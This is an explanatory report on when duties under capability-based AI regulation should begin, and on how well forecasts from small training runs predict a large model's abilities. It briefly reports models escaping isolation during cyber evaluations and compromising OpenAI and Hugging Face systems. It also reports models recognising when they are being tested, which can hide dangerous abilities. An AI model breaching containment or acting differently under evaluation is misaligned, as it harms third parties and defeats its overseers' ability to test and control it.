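# The pre-training timing problem in capability-based AI regulation

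## Why some duties must start before a model can be tested

Capability-based AI regulation places extra duties on the developer of any AI model that reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. The ability might be helping a person without scientific training to make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Typical duties are to guard the model against theft, notify a regulator and test the model before many people use it. Several AI companies have written similar thresholds into their own safety policies.

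Finding out whether a model has reached a threshold requires a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do, run on the model itself. The result depends a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. They may train it further for the task, give it tools such as a search engine, or reword the question. A weak effort can make a dangerous model look harmless, and Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that proving a model lacks an ability is especially hard.

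An evaluation therefore needs a model, or at least a partly trained one. Some of the duties fall due before that.

### One training run, from plan to release

Before a training run, the developer settles the model's design and decides how much data and how many chips to use, then collects and cleans the data. There is no model to test at this stage, but a thief could already take code, data and know-how. In its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts the theft of "algorithmic secrets" as a danger because the thief can use them to build their own model.

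The developer next does proxy runs, which are small, cheap training runs that help predict how the large run will turn out. They produce models that testers can examine and thieves can copy, but these models are usually much weaker than the full-scale one.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest phase of training proper. As the model learns to predict text and other data, its weights are adjusted. These are the very large set of numbers that hold what it has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which can be tested or stolen from the first one onward. Early checkpoints can do little, but late ones may be nearly as capable as the fully pretrained model. Their capabilities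 are harder to test because they have not yet learned to follow instructions well.

Post-training shapes how the pretrained model performs tasks and behaves. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate between training and testing during this phase, so evaluations fit in easily. But a model in reinforcement learning may be running code and using tools. A mistake in its containment can let it reach other people's systems and cause harm without anyone stealing or using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, so a model may well cross a threshold during post-training.

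Internal deployment comes next, when the company's own staff start using the model. Employees can then misuse it, and a model acting with little supervision can do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed, and paused access. Outsiders generally know little about internal deployment.

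Most testing policy focuses on release, the last stage of a model's development. METR compares this approach to crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, well before it is on sale. Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can quickly switch off public access, but the weights stay on its servers, where somebody may still steal them.

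### The condition for being ready in time

Call the moment at which a model crosses a threshold C, and the later moment at which an evaluation shows the crossing M. Let L be the lead time, meaning the time it takes to put a safeguard into working order, and let W be the moment at which the developer receives warning and starts to build. The safeguard is ready only if

W + L ≤ C.

A developer that waits for the evaluation sets W equal to M. Because M comes after C, the condition fails however quickly the developer works, and the model is unprotected for (M − C) + L.

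Suppose a model crosses a threshold in week 8 of its training, an evaluation shows this in week 14, and the required security measures take 20 weeks to install. They are ready in week 34, after 26 weeks of exposure. To have them ready by week 8, the developer would have had to start installing them 12 weeks before training began, when there was no model to evaluate. Faster testing would have helped only a little, because even an instant result in week 8 would have left 20 weeks of exposure.

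Some company policies contain this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, quotes Amazon's commitment to implement safety and security measures "upon determining that an Amazon model has reached a Critical Capability Threshold". This wording allows Amazon to start earlier but does not require it to.

OpenAI's written policy is stricter. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level of capability, and during development for one that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the second rule to a model called Astra. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company found on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days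 later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run while it tried out its safeguards on smaller ones. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had led it to believe the model did meet the Critical threshold.

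The finding was published 25 days after the suspicion, but the model may have gained the ability on neither date, and possibly well before August 7. OpenAI dealt with the shortage of time by stopping work. Developers can do this, but it is expensive (the company itself wrote of "great cost and delays"), and it protects only against the dangers that come from running the model. Existing weights can be stolen as easily during a pause as before it.

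### Weight security, notification and testing

C is the natural deadline for a safeguard in general, but particular duties have deadlines of their own.

Weight security, the protection of a model's weights against theft or leakage, has to start earliest. A theft is permanent, and the thief can continue training where the developer stopped. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and at most about 14% for the large models they knew of. Reinforcement learning has grown since then, but these figures still suggest that someone who steals a checkpoint just below a threshold could push it over the threshold with a small fraction of the original compute. Security should therefore arguably be in place somewhat before the model crosses the threshold, from the first checkpoint that a thief would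 find worth finishing.

A developer can prepare a notice quickly and at little expense, but the regulator needs time to respond. An agency that learns of a dangerous model on the day it appears still has to find staff, ask for documents and decide what to do, so a useful notice arrives early enough for the agency to act. A notice can also be based on a guess, because a mistaken warning wastes little compared with rebuilding data centres unnecessarily.

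A model can't be tested until it exists, and the deadline for testing depends on what the developer plans to do next. METR's minimum is a test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Preparation has to start earlier, because testers need suitable tasks, people who are good at elicitation, and a safe place to run the model. The need for a safe place is easy to underestimate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. A developer therefore needs strong containment in place before it can run the test that shows whether the model requires it.

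### The unexpected capabilities problem

The timing problem is more serious when developers cannot predict that a model will cross a capability threshold. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers often cannot, because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and can also go undetected. The paper calls this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem".

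As developers add computation, data and size, a model's overall error tends to fall smoothly, but particular abilities may not follow the same curve. Researchers have seen several language models go quite suddenly from near failure to competence at tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Whether these jumps are real is disputed. Heim and Koessler note that some may be products of scoring, since a test that accepts only the exact right answer doesn't register partial progress. A smoother measure could help forecasters, but it would help regulators less, because they care about when a model starts getting the answer right.

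Detection is a separate difficulty because a general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than anyone can test, and its abilities can grow after testing ends. According to Anderljung and colleagues, this can happen when customers fine-tune the model on their own data, programmers connect it to tools, or users discover better prompts. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably. In the terms used above, M can come months after C, or the evaluation may never detect the crossing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release. It also finds that new capabilities still sometimes emerge unpredictably, so the original problem remained after three more years of experience.

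Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules should cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, not only those known to have them, because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows. They thought it prudent to assume that any next-generation model at the leading edge might have such capabilities. This approach would also cover some harmless models, and they conceded that their definition was too imprecise to serve as law. A workable rule needs to be based on a feature of the model that a developer can state in advance.

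### What a developer knows before training

Regulators have mostly chosen to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. A training run of that size would take about 53,000 A100s a week at their rated speed, and more chips in practice because they seldom reach that speed.

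Decisions about security have to be made before training, when a developer can already estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data. The developer has good reason to estimate carefully because it must pay for the chips, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Capability evaluations are possible only during and after development, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler judged forecasts of capability "likely still highly unreliable" because forecasters disagreed so much.

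Training compute is also a poor measure of risk. Compute tracks a model's error, error tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. The second model would fall well below the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, but the recent shift towards post-training and longer reasoning makes that look less likely.

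In their scheme, compute is only a first filter. It picks out models that deserve oversight and evaluation, and it can justify a few precautions, such as strong security, that the developer may later drop if the model proves harmless. Capability thresholds then determine what else the developer must do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece, defends the same two steps on grounds of cost, because without a filter every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests on models that almost certainly have no such capabilities. Some alternative filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds necessarily centre on what people can measure, even where that is not quite what they are worried about.

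### Four responses

Developers and lawmakers have four main ways of dealing with the condition W + L ≤ C.

They can predict before training what a model will be able to do, so that W comes early enough. METR recommends this, and also recommends that companies avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle. This only works if the forecast is accurate. A false alarm wastes money, and if the forecast misses a crossing, the model stays exposed for as long as it would have without a forecast.

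Developers can test checkpoints during training. This brings M closer to C but doesn't change L, so on its own it suits safeguards that a developer can switch on quickly. If the developer acts at a score some way below the dangerous one, the test also gives warning before the crossing. How much warning depends on how fast the model is improving.

Under protection by default, developers put safeguards in place for every model of a certain class before training it, so they don't need warning that a particular model is dangerous. The drawback is that they must also do this for models that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI moved toward this approach after the Astra episode. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever an evaluation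 of that particular model has shown.

The remaining response is to use a proxy such as training compute, so that the duty starts when a number the developer already knows reaches a threshold. This gives plenty of notice, but the threshold measures compute rather than danger, and a model can become dangerous without reaching it. Protection by default still usually needs a proxy, because someone has to specify before training which models the default covers.

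## Predicting a large model from smaller training runs

A developer that wants a warning before training has to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. Its own proxy runs are usually the best evidence, because they can share the planned model's design, data and training method. The developer trains several models of increasing size, measures how well each one does, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the planned run. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. Companies adopted the method for commercial reasons. They can typically afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to make good choices about its size and data before training it.

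Forecasts from smaller training runs are most accurate for a large model's overall error in predicting text. They are less accurate for measures closer to what a regulator wants to know, which is what the finished model can do.

### Forecasting the loss

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 2.30 for a probability of 1/10. The loss is the average penalty, so a lower loss means better predictions.

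Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and described their losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this section, L is loss and C is training compute, not the lead time and the crossing of a threshold. N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With the published α of 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the term with N by about a fifth.

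Hoffmann and colleagues used a computer search to find the values of the five constants that brought the formula closest to the observed losses. They started the search from many points to avoid settling on a poor solution, and measured misfit in a way that gives little weight to unusual runs.

They then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had more than four times as many parameters as the largest models behind the formula, so its loss is a fair example of a prediction. With the constants as published,

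L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely, and also that the original computer search had stopped too early because of a poorly chosen setting. The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. Each set of constants gives a different prediction for Chinchilla:

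| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two formulas' predictions are within 3% of each other, but they differ in how much improvement they leave for larger models. Under the unrounded original, more parameters and data could still reduce Chinchilla's loss by up to 0.23, compared with only 0.16 under the corrected formula. Two fits can therefore give similar predictions near the training runs they were based on but increasingly different ones for larger runs.

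A good fit to existing runs is weak evidence that a formula will extrapolate well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the original runs well, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute grows.

Developers can predict much more accurately if they design the small runs for the purpose. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, did this with a series of models called Delphi. According to the model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team recorded a forecast in advance for its largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model using 10²³ operations. The forecast relied on 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Every model in the series followed the same recipe for adjusting settings such as the learning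 rate with scale.

The choice of method still made a large difference. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts of loss on a standard collection of texts for seven large Delphi runs of 10²¹ to 10²³ operations. The Marin team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, and a plain Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. The best method, which used a machine-learning model to correct the Chinchilla formula, missed by 0.009. Its error grew as it extrapolated further, from 0.005 at 10²¹ operations to 0.032 at 10²³.

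### From loss to a test score

After predicting a model's loss, a forecaster still has to predict its test score from that loss, because no capability threshold is written in terms of loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with almost the same loss can differ sharply on a particular task.

One approach predicts a model's test score in two separate steps. The forecaster first predicts a quantity that changes smoothly with scale, such as the loss or the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A second curve, usually S-shaped, then converts this quantity into a score. The smooth quantity reflects partial progress that an exact-answer score misses. Marin Community used this method for Delphi. Its small models scored close to chance on the tests, so it had to fit the second curve to models from other developers.

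The 2024 "model ladder" study by Bhagia and colleagues is an early example of the two-step method. They trained a series of small models and used the probability of the correct answer to infer a larger model's score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the ladder gave strong fits on multiple-choice tests, where the grader compares the probabilities of a few listed answers. They add that it is unclear which smooth quantity to use when the model has to write a program or its own answer. Tests for dangerous capabilities often require this kind of open-ended work.

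The alternative is to fit scores directly to compute, without using the loss. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company fitted a curve to smaller models, trained with a thousandth of the compute, and forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval. The forecast was for the average logarithm of the pass rate across problems. OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even where the average improved smoothly.

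Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, proposed a similar formula for accuracy:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. Suppose α is about 0.3, so ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. A model that scores 6% would then reach 25% with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times, 71% with a thousand times and 84% with ten thousand times. The gains are largest in the middle, so the curve has the S shape that real scores often follow. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero.

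The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted the formula to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, then used it to predict the test scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The predictions missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve tests, from 0.5 on school science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method does worse because its second curve amplifies any error in the first.

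That is good accuracy, but over a much shorter extrapolation than the Delphi loss forecast. The formula also assumes a fixed mixture of training data. When the team trained on general web text alone, its models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. The fit excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance, as small models often do on difficult tests.

### When the small models score zero

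If every proxy run scores close to zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. This is likely for dangerous capabilities, since a threshold usually describes something that earlier models could not do.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got around the problem by giving the small models help. In one version of the method, the model sees the first part of a correct solution before it answers. In another it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has read the solution influences each token the weaker model writes. Weak models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly both with the amount of help and with training compute. The team fitted one S-shaped surface to both variables, and read off the forecast for a large model with the help set to zero.

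They tested this on GSM8K with the Delphi models, the largest of which was trained with 10²³ operations and scored 25.9%. Using the version with a stronger model and runs of at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's total, they forecast this score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same runs was 13 points too low, and adding runs of up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several families of models and three tests, two of them much harder than GSM8K, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's forecasts were sometimes far too high. From the two smallest models in one family, it forecast a score close to 100% for a larger model that scored 12%.

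These forecasts were made after the large models existed, so they are weaker evidence than predictions recorded in advance. The method also needs worked solutions. For a test about biological weapons, experts would have to write them and the developer would have to keep them secret. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests, although they consider doing so a particularly worthwhile next step.

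### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use worked solutions, but their method does not require the model to answer anything. They feed an expert's solution through the model and record how well it predicts each token, using measures such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the model was. They then average each measure over the solution, giving more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones. Combining ten measures with eight ways of weighting them produces 80 proxy metrics, which stand in for a test score. The idea is that a model too weak to solve a problem may still recognise the right steps.

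The team tried this in three settings. In the first, they ranked 18 models on six difficult reasoning tests, using four of the tests to choose how to combine the metrics and the other two to check the ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is none, the combined metrics reached 0.81, against 0.36 for ordinary loss. The second experiment compared 25 sets of training data. Results from very small models correctly predicted which of two sets would produce the better one-billion-parameter model for more than 85% of the pairs. Each small model needed about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute.

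Only the third experiment forecast actual scores. It used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The proxy metric's average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the proxy metric gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, and on one it missed by 6.9 points where the simple compute curve was almost exact.

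The first two experiments produce only rankings, but a developer preparing a filing needs an estimated capability level to compare with a threshold. The third experiment provides a level, but only after about 6% of training is complete, and its result comes from a single model with seven billion parameters. The method looks more useful for early warning during training than for replacing a forecast made beforehand. A developer could still calculate the metrics on its proxy runs and extend the trend to a larger model, but Patel and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such trends hold across model sizes.

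### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining forecasts leave out much of what a modern model learns. Krajewski and colleagues point out that later training can change test scores and may need different formulas. Reinforcement learning is the most important case, and researchers have studied its scaling for a much shorter time than that of pretraining.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off:

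R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, after the developer has used C compute on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B here are different from the constants in the loss formula. If a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 2, it reaches 40% at C_mid, 52% at twice that compute and about 58% at four times.

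The team tested the formula by fitting it to the early part of a run and letting the run continue. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours still held at 45,000. Three repeats of the same training showed that chance alone could move the estimated ceiling by about 2 percentage points.

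Those are extrapolations of two to three times, while the best pretraining forecasts reach 300 times or more. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. The forecast also requires the run to have started, so a developer may get its warning halfway through reinforcement learning, when the model could already be close to the threshold. A forecast before training would need something like a formula that covers pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data together, which Khatri and colleagues leave for future work.

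Small technical choices can also change the ceiling. In one experiment, the team raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% by making the calculations in the model's last layer more precise. The team also found that a method that looks better at low compute can end up worse at high compute. If a developer improves its training method after filing a forecast, the old curve may no longer apply.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) argues that most training runs stop long before the performance curve levels off, so the data provide little evidence of how high it would go.

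In the simpler formula tested in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. This can't continue indefinitely, because no score can pass 100%. Both formulas fit the observed part of the runs almost perfectly. When extended to as much as twice that compute, their predictions were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer than mathematics to the skills a model needs to break into a computer system.

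### What a developer could file before training

A filing could give a central estimate, an interval around it, and the runs behind both.

The developer would base the central estimate on the planned number of parameters, tokens and operations, and state the expected loss and scores on named tests. It should also state how much elicitation each score assumes, and give separate figures for the model after pretraining and after post-training. The post-training figure is the one that matters for a threshold, and it is much harder to support. For now, the developer would probably have to add an allowance based on how much post-training improved its earlier models. None of the studies above forecast results on a test of a dangerous capability, so the first filings would have little evidence that such forecasts are accurate.

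A forecast's interval matters more than its central estimate when the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and part of the interval falls on the other. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% on a test of biological knowledge, and a developer forecasts 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 65%. The central estimate is well below the threshold, but if scores above and below the interval are equally likely, there is a 5% chance of a score above 65% and a somewhat larger chance of crossing 60%.

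An interval that reflects the full uncertainty in a prediction is hard to calculate. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors but no calibrated intervals. One common technique is to refit the formula to many random resamples of the small runs and measure how much the prediction varies. This captures uncertainty about the formula's constants but assumes that the formula itself is correct. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) offers an algorithm that searches for the most extreme predictions among all the fits that describe the small runs acceptably, which would show a regulator how widely predictions can differ and still be consistent with the data.

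A developer can also hold back its largest proxy runs, forecast them from the others and report the errors. This check is useful, but it tends to make the method look more accurate than it is. The best method in *Meta Models* had an average error of 0.0044 on runs held back from the small set, and 0.032 on the run at 10²³ operations. An interval based on the first figure would have been about seven times too narrow.

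The history of the Chinchilla formula is a good reason to file the runs themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The same faulty computer search had produced the narrow interval. Outsiders could show this only by recovering the data from a graph, whereas a regulator with a table of the runs could have repeated the fit in an afternoon.

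The table should list each run's size, tokens, compute and results, including any runs the developer left out and why. Leaving some out can be sensible, as when Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of their training, but it can also let a developer choose the answer it prefers. The table should also show repeats. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one run at each size instead of averaging several with different random starting points, their mean error on the Delphi models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Repeats don't take much compute at small scale, so a developer has little excuse for omitting them.

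Finally, the developer should settle the formula, tests and forecast before the large run begins, as the Marin team did. A dated filing can later be compared with the finished model.

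## Where forecasts from small runs fail

Suppose a law required weight security and notification whenever a developer's forecast put a planned model at or above a capability threshold. The forecast would then be the legal trigger for these duties, and an error in it could impose them too late or on a harmless model. Forecasts from proxy runs can go wrong in several ways, and each affects the trigger differently.

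### Sudden jumps in score

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published examples of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not, which they called emergent. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did not rise until about 10²³, so the point at which one family of models improved was a poor guide to when another would.

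Experts can misread a score that stays flat as models grow. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type, just by using more compute. Before PaLM, a developer could have forecast in good faith that its next model would lack the ability, and a regulatory trigger based on that forecast would not have imposed any duties.

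Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many jumps come from the scoring rule. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

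Their explanation for exact-match scoring is simple arithmetic. If a task has L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^L. (In the paper, the steps are the tokens of an answer.) For a ten-step task:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
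| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole task goes from about 11% to 60%.

The team checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring the whole answer to be correct, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. In the example above, a model with an accuracy of 0.70 per step would more likely than not score zero on a test of 20 tasks. Developers can avoid some false zeros by testing their proxy runs on more tasks.

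This helps a forecaster, but if making a weapon takes ten steps, the law still depends on the success rate for the whole task. A developer can forecast accuracy per step and calculate the whole-task rate from it, but the calculation magnifies errors. A forecast of 90% per step, give or take 3 percentage points, becomes anything from 25% to 48% for all ten steps. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not hold even for their own problems, and a laboratory procedure may have one step at which nearly everyone fails.

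Wei and colleagues found that, on six emergent tasks, loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. The 2023 reply, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", does not rule out that some jumps are real. A smooth measure such as loss is still worth filing because it can show a model getting closer to a threshold while its score is still zero.

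Smoother scoring may not be enough to make results on multiple-choice tests predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve such tests. On a set of hard science questions, the correlation between training compute and the log-probability a model gave the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, as the usual scores require, that share fell to about 40%. The rescaled probabilities also depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong option, which changed less regularly with scale. The Brier score, a smooth measure that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not restore predictability.

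Chance can produce jumps too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set details such as a model's starting weights. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The split remained when the team used a continuous measure based on loss.

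In a more realistic test, the same team made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each, and trained them further on the same data. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format, while others scored near zero. Copies of a model three times as large consistently learned to do so.

Repeating a very large training run dozens of times would cost too much, so it is hard to know whether the results of these runs also depend on luck. If they do, a forecast has to be a probability, such as a 30% chance that the model will gain the ability, and the law has to state how high that probability must be for the duty to apply.

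### Unreliable fits

Even when scores don't jump, they may not follow a curve that a forecaster can extend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula linking score to loss to fit closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, changed direction partway, jumped, were very noisy, or showed no clear trend. Even the 39% arguably overstates how many tasks can be forecast, because a formula that fits existing models closely does not guarantee accurate predictions for larger ones.

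The trend can also depend on how testers set up the test. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores moved up and down in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. Both groups trained their models on C4, a collection of web text, but their architectures and question formats differed, and one group offered fewer answer choices. If a law named a test without fixing its format, a developer could choose the format whose trend suited it best.

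Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they think better techniques may overcome the problem. Krajewski and colleagues' accurate forecasts suggest that results on some tests can be predicted well. But a regulator can't choose which dangers to worry about by how predictable they are.

Poor tuning is one reason forecasts from small runs fail. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied models with as few as 4 million parameters. These were very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not recover a reliable scaling law. The law became clear at 64 combinations but was accurate only at 256. This much tuning is practical because one run with a billion parameters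 takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Long extrapolations remained risky even with good tuning. The fitted laws held over about one order of magnitude, but when the team fitted curves to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged further out. A regulator reading a table of proxy runs should therefore ask how many settings the developer tried at each size and how far the forecast extends beyond the largest run.

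Developers also use proxy runs to choose their training data, and small runs can rank the choices wrongly. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data recipes, which are ways of selecting, filtering and mixing training text. They ranked them once using models with 125 million parameters, and again using models with a billion parameters and settings tuned separately for each recipe. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small models used a standard learning rate. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two recipes.

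Training the small models with a very low learning rate largely solved this, raising the correlation between the rankings above 0.95. However, the rankings only show which recipe is better. The small models are deliberately undertrained, so their scores do not directly indicate how well the full-scale model will perform.

Ranking errors matter to a legal trigger because they make developers change their plans. A developer that discovers a better recipe after filing will probably switch to it, leaving a forecast for a model that nobody will train. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities at the same loss, but Lourie and colleagues warned in 2026 that this relationship does not hold when the data changes. A trigger would need to require a new forecast whenever the data changes substantially.

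### Changes after pretraining

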